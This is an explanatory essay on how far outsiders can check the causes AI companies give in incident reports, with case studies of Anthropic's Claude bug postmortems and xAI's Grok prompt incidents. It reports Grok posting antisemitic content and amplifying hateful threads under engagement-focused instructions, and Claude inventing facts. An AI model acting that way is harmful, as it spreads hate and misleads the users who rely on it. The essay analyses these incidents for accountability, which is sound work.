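# Verifiability of causal claims in AI company incident reports

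## What a causal claim asserts and what it takes to check one

An incident report, or postmortem, is a company's published account of a failure, its causes and its remedies. The form comes from software engineering. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in Google's handbook on running large online services, defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, the steps taken to limit it, its root causes, and the work that should prevent a repeat. Google's engineers write these documents mostly for one another, so a reader who doubts an explanation usually works for the company that holds the logs. Senior colleagues review each draft and ask, among other things, whether someone kept the key data and whether the root cause goes deep enough.

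AI developers have adopted the incident report for chatbots and for agents (models that act through tools such as a web browser). In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic (which develops Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and xAI (Grok) each published explanations of why a model had misbehaved. Most readers cannot see the records behind them. Some of the explanations concern ordinary software bugs. Others concern what a model learned in training or what it believed at the time, and those are much harder to check.

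The incident reports all rest on causal claims. A causal claim is a statement that the failure would not have happened, or would have been rarer, if some named factor had been different. The factors a company can blame depend on how it builds the chatbot.

### How companies train and serve a chatbot

A chatbot is built around a language model, a neural network whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights in stages. In pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The result is a base model, which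 has broad knowledge but no settled way of answering.

Post-training shapes how the model responds. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate chosen example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. The score may be based on human raters' preferences or on an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. Developers alternate between training and testing, and save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. The model learns its behaviors through training and nobody writes them down as rules, so an engineer can't find them by searching the code.

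Then the company adds software around the model. A system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, goes in front of whatever the user types. Filters screen questions and answers, tools fetch web pages, and other code passes each request to one of many servers. Many current models also write a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning text, before they answer. The model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. After release, the company continues to fine-tune the model, edit the system prompt, and replace some of the code. A chatbot may behave differently from one day to the next for any of these reasons, or for several at once.

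### Six kinds of claim

In a hypothetical case, a company reports that its chatbot now cites nonexistent articles in 5% of its answers, up from 4%.

The simplest claim here is that the event happened, meaning that the false references appeared at that rate between certain dates. This claim doesn't include a cause, but all the others depend on it.

The company might then blame a software fault, such as a bug that discarded the chatbot's search results before they reached the model. Or it might blame an instruction, such as a new line in the system prompt telling the model to back every statement with a source. Such edits are routine. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a line Anthropic added in September 2024 about how Claude should answer questions on news from after its training data ends.

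A training claim places the cause earlier, in the model's training. Perhaps raters preferred answers with references, so the reward signal favored such answers, and the model learned to produce references whether or not the cited articles existed.

Some explanations describe what the model believed or wanted, such as that it "thought" the articles were real or was "trying" to please the user. Ezell and colleagues sort agents' failures into errors of observation, understanding, decision and action, and add that these labels describe flaws in outputs and behavior without implying a human-like mind. That seems the right way to read claims about beliefs and wants too. A claim about belief is testable if it predicts what the model will do when its information changes. If the model cited an article because it took the article to be real, a search result showing that no such article exists should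 stop it from citing the article. The chain of thought is the obvious evidence, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always match the process that produced the answer. Anthropic has also had to revise its own account of what its models believed during security tests.

Statements about remedies, such as "this fix will stop it" and "this safeguard would have prevented it", are also causal claims, about a factor that was missing at the time. They can be true even if the diagnosis is false. For example, a filter that looks up every reference in a library catalogue would reduce the number of false references whether the search bug, the system prompt or the reward signal caused them. A company that installs the filter and sees the rate fall has learned that the filter works, but not which of the three caused the problem.

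### The records and who holds them

Different records bear on different claims, and none of them settles a cause by itself.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and transcripts | What the model received and answered, when, and in which version | Why it answered that way |
| System prompts and their change history | Which instructions were in force on a given date | Whether they altered the answers |
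| Code change history and server logs | When a fault went live and which requests passed through it | Whether the fault produced the behavior |
| Evaluation results | How often the behavior appeared in tests before and after a change | Behavior on questions outside the tests |
| Training data | Whether the model had examples to imitate | Whether those examples mattered |
| Reward settings and scores | Whether the behavior earned higher scores | Whether it would have arisen anyway |
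| Checkpoints | At which stage of training the behavior appeared | Which part of that stage produced it |

Outsiders have very little of this. Users have their own conversations, and a company may publish its system prompts. Public databases of AI incidents draw on news articles and voluntary submissions, and Ezell and colleagues found that they lack the activity logs and system details an investigator would need. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, but the indicators and the list of companies both changed between the two years, so the size of the drop is less informative than the level. Training data was among the topics the companies disclosed least about. They published many evaluations, but often with too little detail for others to repeat them.

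Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some records, since logs contain users' private conversations and training methods are trade secrets. Records also expire. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers the option of having nothing stored. An investigator who arrives three months after an incident may find that the evidence no longer exists, even if the company cooperates fully.

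### Cause as the result of an intervention

Suppose the false references became more common in the week after the company edited its system prompt. That timing alone does not show that the edit caused the increase. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses a barometer to explain why. The needle reliably falls before a storm because falling air pressure causes both, but pushing the needle down by hand does not produce a storm.

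The computer scientist Judea Pearl built this difference into his notation. Observing that a factor has some value is one thing; *do* marks that someone has set it to that value, cutting it loose from whatever normally determines it. For a factor *c* and a behavior *B*, the effect is then

effect of *c* on *B* = P(*B* | do(*c*)) − P(*B* | do(not *c*)), with other factors held fixed.

A factor's effect is the probability of the behavior when someone adds the factor minus its probability when someone removes it. If a new line in the system prompt raises the rate of false references from 4% to 5%, the line's effect is one percentage point.

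A causal claim depends heavily on the condition "with other factors held fixed." The philosopher James Woodward spelled out what a clean intervention requires. It must fully determine the factor, affect the outcome only through that factor, not depend on anything else that affects the outcome, and leave the outcome's other causes unchanged. Each condition rules out a common mistake. A drug trial without a placebo violates the second, because patients may recover from being given a pill rather than from the drug in it. Deleting a long instruction from a system prompt has a similar flaw, because it also shortens the prompt. A careful tester would replace the instruction with a neutral passage of the same length. If a company compares last month's answers with this month's, the difference may come from users asking different questions. Randomly assigning each incoming question to one of two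 versions of the system removes this problem.

Rolling back a release is a kind of intervention, and if the misbehavior then stops, that is evidence that something in the release contributed to it. But a rollback removes every change in the release at once, so it doesn't show which ones mattered. Changes can also interact. The size of a change's effect depends on the conditions under which it is measured, and two changes that each look harmless alone may do damage together. OpenAI gave this explanation for an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users.

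Timing is also weaker evidence of a cause when it is based on public complaints. Once a few screenshots of false references circulate, more people look for them, so complaints rise even if the rate of false references has not changed.

### "Could cause" and "did cause"

An experiment of this kind shows that a factor *can* produce a behavior, but incident reports usually make the stronger claim that it *did* produce the behavior on a particular occasion. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) illustrates the difference with a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show both that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. The court held that they had not shown the first for doses of 10, 20 or 40 mg. It was willing to consider it for 80 mg, but found that the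 women whose cases it examined could not show that the drug had caused their own diabetes.

Under the legal "but for" test, the drug caused her diabetes if she would not have developed it without the drug. Nobody can observe what would have happened without it, but data on other people can bound the probability that the drug was the cause. The probability that a factor caused a given case is at least 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the risk ratio, the rate with the factor divided by the rate without it. In the prompt example, 50 of 1,000 answers contain false references with the new line, and 40 would have without it. The line therefore caused at least 10 of the 50, which gives a lower bound of 1 − 4/5, or 20%. It may have caused more, even all 50, if it also prevented some false references. The data therefore allow any probability from 20% to 100%. This range assumes that the case at hand resembles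 the ones in the data and that nothing else distinguishes answers with the line from answers without it.

Companies can do better than the court could, because they can ask a chatbot the same question again. If a log preserves the exact conversation, the model version and the settings, an engineer can rerun that conversation hundreds of times with the suspect line and hundreds of times without it, which an outsider with only a screenshot cannot do. If the false reference appears in 90% of the reruns with the line and 2% of those without it, the lower bound for that conversation is about 98%.

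### How many answers it takes

Small effects need a lot of data. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide from Anthropic, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to tell two models apart. For independent yes-or-no outcomes with one answer per question, it comes down to

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it exists. With rates of 4% and 5%, this gives 7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.0475) / 0.0001, or about 6,740 answers from each version.

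With 100 answers from each, the 4% version would produce at least as many false references as the 5% version in more than four comparisons out of ten. A handful of screenshots is weaker evidence still, because people post the strange answers rather than the ordinary ones. A genuine screenshot proves that the behavior can occur, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the behavior became more common.

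When many test questions concern the same passage of text, their results tend to rise and fall together, which widens the margin of error. Miller found one reading test on which accounting for this tripled the margin, so the same precision would require roughly nine times as many answers. Asking both versions the same questions narrows the margin. Published comparisons often ignore these effects. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, reports a re-analysis of one public ranking of models in which a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant.

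Large effects are easier to detect. By the same formula, fewer than twenty answers per version would distinguish a rate of 4% from one of 40%, although the approximation is rough for samples that small. An outsider with an ordinary account can therefore check a claim of a large effect but is unlikely to be able to check a claim of a small one. Claims that a fix has removed a rare behavior are among the hardest to check, because seeing no case in 300 answers rules out only rates above 1%, with 95% confidence.

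### Five levels of checking

How thoroughly a reader can test an explanation depends on what the company has released and what the reader can run. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on access for AI auditors, notes that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, leaving aside resources. Checking can be divided into five levels, ordered roughly by the access they require.

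At Level 1, the reader checks, by reading alone, whether the dates, numbers and mechanism are consistent with each other and with what is already public. For example, a prompt edit made on May 10 cannot explain false references from April. This check can rule out an explanation but can hardly ever confirm one, since a wrong explanation can also be consistent.

Level 2 is reproducing the behavior. An outsider prompts the system and counts how often the behavior occurs, which tests whether the event is real and how common it is. It helps greatly if the company releases a reproducible test case, meaning material that others can use to trigger the behavior. By the time a report appears, though, the company has usually changed the system, in which case a failure to reproduce the behavior is very weak evidence against the report.

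Level 3 is reproducing the cause by intervention. A tester adds or removes the suspected factor, holds everything else fixed, and compares how often the outcome occurs. Removing a factor is called ablation. If the suspected factor is an instruction whose exact wording the company has published, an outsider who can set the system prompt can run this test in an afternoon. Testing a software fault requires the code, or a description detailed enough to rebuild it. For claims about what a model believed, the useful method is resampling, in which the tester restarts the model from a chosen point in a transcript, changes the information it was given, and counts how often it responds in each way. Anyone who can switch a safeguard on and off can also use intervention to measure what it prevents.

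Level 4 is inspecting internal records. An experiment can show that an instruction produces false references, but only the change history and the logs can show that the instruction was in force when users saw them. A "did cause" claim normally needs both kinds of evidence. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes access to a model's inner workings, such as its weights, from "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the company's own evaluation results. Both let an auditor look for causes that questioning the model would miss. For claims about training, some methods trace a behavior to particular training examples. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends them as a way to study how harmful behaviors emerge. These methods identify candidate causes, but it still takes an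 experiment to test whether the model would have behaved differently without those examples.

Level 5 is retraining without the suspected cause, which is the direct test of a training claim and by far the most expensive. The International AI Safety Report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies can spend less by starting from a checkpoint saved just before the suspected stage, or by repeating the experiment on a smaller model. The checkpoint is the better option if the suspected cause entered late in training, but it doesn't help if the cause lies in the pretraining data. A smaller model may leave out causal processes that become important only at full scale, a problem the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises about laboratory models of earthquakes.

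Retraining a model without certain documents also requires deciding whether to drop or replace them. Dropping them leaves the model with less data, and replacing them adds something new, so the two experiments could give different results. Training is also partly random, so two runs on identical data can produce somewhat different models. A comparison of one original model with one retrained model therefore has, in effect, a sample size of one on each side. Collecting 6,740 answers from each would reliably show that the two models differ, but someone would have to train several of each to show that removing the documents caused the difference.

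## Anthropic's reports on software faults that degraded Claude

Software faults are the easiest causes to check, because engineers can read the code, find out when it changed and undo the change. Anthropic has published two incident reports about such faults, each after weeks of complaints that Claude had become worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers bugs in the servers that run the models, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) covers changes to Claude Code, the company's programming agent.

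### Three server bugs in August 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chips (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and sells access directly and through Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. On August 5, its software began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once.

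At first, 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. On August 29 engineers made a routine load-balancing change, and the share rose to 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that after one message in a conversation went to a wrong server, later ones tended to go there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic did not publish how many had dozens misrouted, which matters because sticky routing could concentrate the errors on some users.

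It also did not explain why a server configured for very long inputs gave worse answers to short ones. The claim is plausible, because some methods of extending a model's input length hurt its performance on short texts, but readers have to take it on trust.

On August 25, engineers loaded a faulty configuration onto the TPU servers. A speed optimization then occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that rarely belong in the answer. Users might find a Thai greeting in the middle of a reply to an English question, or an obvious syntax error in generated code. The problem lasted until August 28 for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 and until September 2 for Sonnet 4, and did not affect Bedrock or Vertex AI customers. Thai words in English answers are easy to spot, so users could check these dates against their saved conversations. A batch of such answers from early August, or from Bedrock, would have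 contradicted Anthropic's explanation.

The compiler bug affected how Claude's next token was chosen. A model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it then draws one at random. To avoid nonsense, Anthropic's software draws only from the most probable tokens, taking enough of them for their probabilities to add up to a threshold, usually 0.99 or 0.999. The software therefore has to rank the tokens quickly, while their probabilities are spread across dozens of chips.

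In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most probable token. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32-bit arithmetic for speed. The probabilities 0.4000 and 0.4005, for instance, both round to 0.4004 in the 16-bit format but stay distinct in the 32-bit one. Two steps could therefore identify different tokens as the most probable, and the token could be dropped. The engineers added a workaround.

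In August 2025 Anthropic believed it had dealt with the root cause, so it rewrote the code and removed the patch. But the patch had been hiding another bug. To find the top tokens quickly, the software used an approximate search, which should make mistakes only among the least likely tokens. With some configurations it returned completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. By the "but for" test, both the removal of the patch and the flawed search caused the failure.

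Anthropic printed short programs that reproduce the arithmetic mismatch and the search bug. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the programmer Mike Hearn complained on the forum Hacker News that the test for the compiler bug only printed its output and was more of a "repro case" than a proper automated test. A repro case is still useful to outsiders, because they can run it themselves. The search works correctly on ordinary processors, so a tester would need to rent a TPU and install the compiler as it was that August. Reproducing the bug would show that it could have garbled Claude's answers, but checking whether it did would require Anthropic's records. Anthropic reported different levels of confidence for different models. It confirmed the effect on Haiku 3.5, suspected one on Opus 3 because users' complaints matched,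 and could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there anyway.

Anthropic's diagnosis had also changed. On September 9, in *Model output quality* (2025), a running log on its status page, the company named two bugs, declared both resolved, and listed Sonnet 4 among the models the second had affected. The final report, eight days later, described three bugs. Early diagnoses are often incomplete, and the first notice may have merged two of the bugs. The change is still a reason for caution about the report's stronger claim that infrastructure bugs "alone" had caused the problems users reported.

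### Why the company's tests missed them

Suppose a misrouted coding request fails 40% of the time instead of 30%. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall failure rate rises by 0.08 percentage points. A test would need more than five million answers from each version to detect that increase, according to the sample-size formula in Miller's guide. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, it would still need about 13,000 from each.

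Those figures hold only if the tests run on the affected servers. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, which suggests it had not been doing so. It also conceded that its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

Anthropic's privacy rules also made the faults harder to trace, because they limit how and when engineers may look at conversations, especially ones that users have not sent in as feedback. Willison (2025), an independent developer who writes about language models, singled out this difficulty. Engineers could not freely read the bad answers, and the users who received them knew nothing about the servers, so neither group could quickly match complaints to changes. When complaints surged on August 29, Anthropic did not at first connect them with the load change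 made that day.

### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

Claude Code's client is a program on the user's computer that adds a system prompt and settings to each request and sends it to a model on Anthropic's servers. In April 2026, Anthropic traced two months of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. It wrote that its API, which other software uses to reach the models directly, was unaffected.

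The first change was a deliberate one to reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers. At the "high" level, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default to "medium", which in its own tests had led to slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. Anthropic notified users of the change, and most of them stayed on the default. After complaints, Anthropic called the change the wrong tradeoff and reversed it on April 7.

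On March 26 Anthropic shipped a change meant to make old sessions cheaper to resume. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the client was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once. A bug made it do this on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block of reasoning. Claude kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made earlier edits, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. It also believes the bug made usage limits run out faster, because the shortened requests no longer matched the stored text that makes repeated requests cheaper, but it gave no figures for this.

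The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. An unrelated internal experiment made it harder for engineers to reproduce, as did a change in how the client displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most sessions. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on April 16, it added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final answers, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After complaints, engineers tested the effect of removing individual lines from the prompt, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

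This is the only intervention in either report with a measured effect, but the number is hard to interpret. Anthropic did not name the evaluation, give its size or margin of error, or say how many other evaluations showed no effect. If a harmless line were tested on 20 independent evaluations, the chance of at least one statistically significant drop would be about 40%. A fluke is less likely here because both models' scores dropped. Anthropic also wrote that the line caused damage in combination with other prompt changes, and removing lines one at a time does not measure the effects of combinations.

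### Who can test which claim

| Claim | Who can test it | How |
|---|---|---|
| The compiler bug exists | Anyone with a TPU and the old compiler | Run the published code |
| Answers contained stray characters from August 25 | Users who saved their conversations | Compare dates and platforms |
| Up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers | Anthropic | Routing logs |
| The wrong servers gave worse answers | Anthropic | Send the same requests to both kinds of server |
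| Medium effort gives worse answers than high | Anyone with an account | Run the same tasks at both settings |
| The client kept deleting earlier reasoning | Anyone who can run an old version | Leave a session idle for an hour, then inspect its requests |
| Losing that reasoning makes Claude forgetful | Anyone with API access | Delete it from copies of the same conversation |
| The length limit lowers coding quality | Anyone with API access | Run tasks with and without the line |
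| The line cost 3% on one evaluation | Anthropic | Repeat the unnamed evaluation |
| The API was unaffected | Anyone who saved API answers from before March | Compare them with later answers |
| Anthropic never intentionally degrades its models | Nobody outside | Internal messages and decisions might show it |

Outsiders can test more of the April claims than the September ones, because the client's requests leave from the user's own machine. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) gives dated release notes for each version, and the April report names 2.1.101 as the version that fixed the deletion bug. A tester can run an earlier version and watch what it sends. Anthropic also named the API option that it had misused in the client, so a tester can use that option to delete the reasoning without the old client. These tests work only while Anthropic still serves the relevant models.

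The prompt line is easy to try, but measuring its effect takes many answers. Confirming a drop of three percentage points in the pass rate, from 60% to 57% for example, would take about 4,200 answers from each version, or fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks.

No one can test Anthropic's statement "We never intentionally degrade our models" without a definition of "models". Anthropic lowered the default effort knowing that answers would be slightly worse. The statement is consistent with that decision only if "models" means the weights and servers and excludes the product people pay for, which is what users complaining about Claude Code mostly cared about.

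### What users had measured

The most detailed complaint was an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, that a user posted on GitHub weeks before the April report. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the analysis from the logs. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* linked the user's account to Stella Laurenzo, AMD's senior director of AI.

Claude made 6.2% of its edits to files it had not first read between January 30 and February 12, and 33.7% between March 8 and March 23. Users interrupted to correct it 0.9 times per thousand tool calls in the earlier period and 5.9 times in the later one. Claude Code began hiding the reasoning text in March, so the analysis estimated how much the model was thinking from the length of the signature attached to each block of reasoning. Signature length closely tracked text length (a correlation of 0.97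 over 7,146 blocks). By this estimate, the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters in the period up to February 8 to about 720 in late February and around 600 in March.

Most of that fall came before March 4, the date of the earliest change in Anthropic's report. The edit figures end on March 23, three days before the deletion bug appeared. Of the three changes Anthropic described, only the lower default effort could have affected these data. Even that is doubtful, because one of the people behind the analysis said the team had been using maximum effort, but did not say since when.

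Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny on Hacker News, offered a different explanation for the problems in February. Claude Code had switched to "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides how long to think, when Opus 4.6 launched on February 9. He added that hiding the reasoning changed only the display. He then read five transcripts from another user. All of them had run at high effort, so the default effort level was not the cause. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number or a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suggested switching adaptive thinking off. The user did so and reported similarly poor results.

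Five transcripts and one user's failed fix are weak evidence. But Cherny had named a specific mechanism, adaptive thinking, and shown how to test it. Anthropic's report, published about two weeks later, does not mention this mechanism, even to rule it out. InfoQ (2026) noted that the report also omits an issue users had raised, that Claude Code sends some tasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than people expect.

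The log analysis has its own weaknesses. It covers one team, whose tasks changed from week to week, and its baseline ends just as a new model and a new way of thinking were introduced. Its inference that Anthropic was rationing thought when demand was high is based on reasoning being shorter in the early evening in California than late at night, but people may do different work at 7 p.m. and at 11 p.m. Sending the same prompts every hour with the same settings, which any customer could do, would test whether the time of day has an effect, but not the intent behind one.

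Fixed tests avoid the problem of shifting tasks. After the September report, a group called MarginLab began running Claude Code every day on a subset of SWE-Bench-Pro, a set of programming problems. According to FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, the tracker always uses the latest client, so it measures what users get but cannot separate model changes from client changes. In early 2026, qwesr123's *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking* pointed to a statistically significant drop of about 4% over a month. The tracker was still running Opus 4.5 at the time, so the drop came before every change in the April report. With 50 problems a day, one day's score has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Automated runs also do not sit idle for an hour, so this kind of test would have missed the deletion bug however many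 problems it used.

Some measurements were wrong. On April 12, BridgeMind posted that Opus 4.6's score on its hallucination test had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, which VentureBeat described as some of the main evidence in the case against Anthropic. Okoth (2026) reported in *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'* that critics soon found the two runs had used test sets of different sizes, and that the score had barely changed on the tasks common to both. Willison (2026) concluded from Anthropic's report that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems" in the software around the models. That conclusion is fair for March and April, but it doesn't explain the February data.

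### Testing whether an API still serves the same model

Accuracy is a crude way to detect a changed model, since two models can get the same score with quite different answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared the answers themselves. A tester collects one sample from a reference, such as a model's published weights or the same API at an earlier date, and another from the API under suspicion. For two answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which they have the same token. It then computes

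distance = average similarity within the reference sample + average similarity within the new sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples.

If both samples come from the same model, the distance should be near zero. To see how large it can get by chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two samples many times and recomputes the distance each time.

With 25 prompts, an average of ten answers per prompt and at most 50 tokens per answer, the test detected a range of alterations, including compressed weights and hidden watermarks, with a median probability of 77.4%. It also caught most swaps of one model for another, and some fine-tuning after only 42 training steps. It was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar each, and found that 11 gave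 answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, so an outsider needs answers saved earlier or obtained from another seller for comparison. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared sellers in a study of "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models. It applied the test to three sellers, with the official API as the reference, and also used a method that identifies a model from characteristic answers. At one seller, the models sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both differed from the official versions on sets of mathematics and science questions. The study also cautions that passing the test does not prove honest service, since the test covers only the prompts someone tried.

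Intermittent faults are particularly hard to catch this way. If a fraction *f* of answers comes from a faulty server, the distance is *f*² times what it would be if every answer did. At the August 2025 peak of 16%, that is 2.6% of the full distance. At the original 0.8%, it is less than 0.01%, and a sample of 250 answers would have contained about two from a faulty server.

A detected difference also does not show what changed or whether answers became worse. A log is sometimes better evidence of what changed. In June 2026, Anthropic's apps passed prompts flagged by its safety filters from Claude Fable 5 to the weaker Opus 4.8, and Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, evaluators had to search for those events to find out which model had answered.

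An outsider could have tested the claim that the API was unaffected in spring 2026 by saving a few hundred answers from Opus 4.6 in February and comparing them with a new set in April. The test would have cost a few dollars and could have revealed a large and steady change in the model, but nobody can collect the February answers now.

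## xAI's explanations of Grok's posts by prompt instructions

A system prompt is plain text, so a claim that one caused a chatbot's behavior should be easy to check. A tester needs the exact wording of the blamed instruction, the rest of the prompt, and the same model. In 2025 xAI twice blamed prompt instructions for offensive posts by its chatbot Grok, which replies publicly on the social network X when a user tags @grok. xAI did not release everything needed for a test in either case.

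### "White genocide" in May 2025

In mid-May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about baseball, animals or taxes. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes one reply that never mentions baseball, although the question was about a pitcher's pay. xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, and that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

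This explanation fits Grok's behavior, since the replies started suddenly, kept to one subject and had nothing to do with the questions. In 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About White Genocide?*, Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech said that models can act unpredictably on hidden instructions, especially ones that conflict with other instructions.

xAI did not publish the wording of the instruction. When users asked, Grok described an instruction to treat the "white genocide" narrative as real and to bring it up in answers to unrelated questions. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* cautions that Grok is not a reliable source, since language models often make things up. An outsider could still put the instruction Grok described into a system prompt and count how often Grok brings up South Africa when asked about baseball. A high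 count would show that such an instruction could cause the replies, but not that anyone had added it on May 14.

Around the same time, Grok expressed doubt about the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. xAI did not clarify whether this had the same cause, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). An instruction about South Africa would not obviously produce doubt about the Holocaust.

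xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have a team monitor the bot around the clock. Less than eight weeks later, Grok was praising Hitler.

### The old instructions in July 2025

On July 8, Grok named Hitler as the best person to deal with "anti-white hate", linked Jewish surnames to extremism, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI first promised to update the model "where training could be improved". The next day Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Late on July 11 the company gave a third explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported at length.

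In this account, an update to code "upstream" of the bot caused the posts. The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and added deprecated instructions, which engineers had retired but left in the code, to the model's input. It stayed live for 16 hours, until xAI switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m. on July 8. xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model".

*Groks instructies*, a page that reproduces the full statement, includes all eleven of the added instructions. xAI held three of them responsible:

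- "You tell it like it is", followed by a clause saying that Grok does not mind offending the politically correct.
- An instruction on matching the post: "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response."
- An instruction on style: "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", followed by a request not to repeat information from the original post.

xAI wrote that it had found these lines through "multiple ablations and experiments". They had led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its "core values", it said, and to reinforce whatever leanings were already in the thread, including hate speech.

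Ablation is the right method, but xAI published no results from it. Anthropic at least gave a figure when it blamed a line in Claude Code's prompt. xAI did not say how many replies it generated, how often they were antisemitic with the eleven lines in place, or how far the rate fell when it removed each one. It also did not say whether it removed the lines singly or together, which matters because the second and third give much the same instruction. If either is enough to make Grok copy a hateful thread, removing them one at a time will show no effect from either. Testing every combination of the eleven lines would take 2,048 versions of the prompt.

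The statement is also careless about wording. The full list has "You tell like it is", where the line xAI blamed has "You tell it like it is". Another passage quotes an instruction to "follow the tone and context", which is not in the list. These slips probably make little difference to Grok's behavior, but someone trying to reproduce it should know which text the model received.

### The lines that reporters had found

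Before the worst posts appeared, people reading xAI's GitHub repository had noticed different lines in Grok's prompt. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI had added instructions to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. On the morning of July 8, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that users were already complaining of a political shift, which the programmer Lucas Hansen attributed to these edits.

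Willison at first guessed that the same lines had caused the antisemitic posts. After xAI's statement, he checked the repository's history and found that it had never contained the "tell it like it is" line. The text that the code added to the prompt had never been in the public files.

xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line on July 8, which suggests that it suspected the line too. Its later statement does not mention the deletion. A week afterwards xAI restored a prompt that allowed such answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. That would be a strange decision if xAI's own experiments had implicated the line. It doesn't rule out that the line made the old instructions worse, though, and xAI did not say whether it tested the two together.

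A third possible cause among the public edits was a larger change two days earlier, which a commenter quoted in thezvi's *No, Grok, No* pointed to. It had removed warnings to be cautious about posts on X and web search results. Without those warnings, a bot might be more easily led by an extremist thread.

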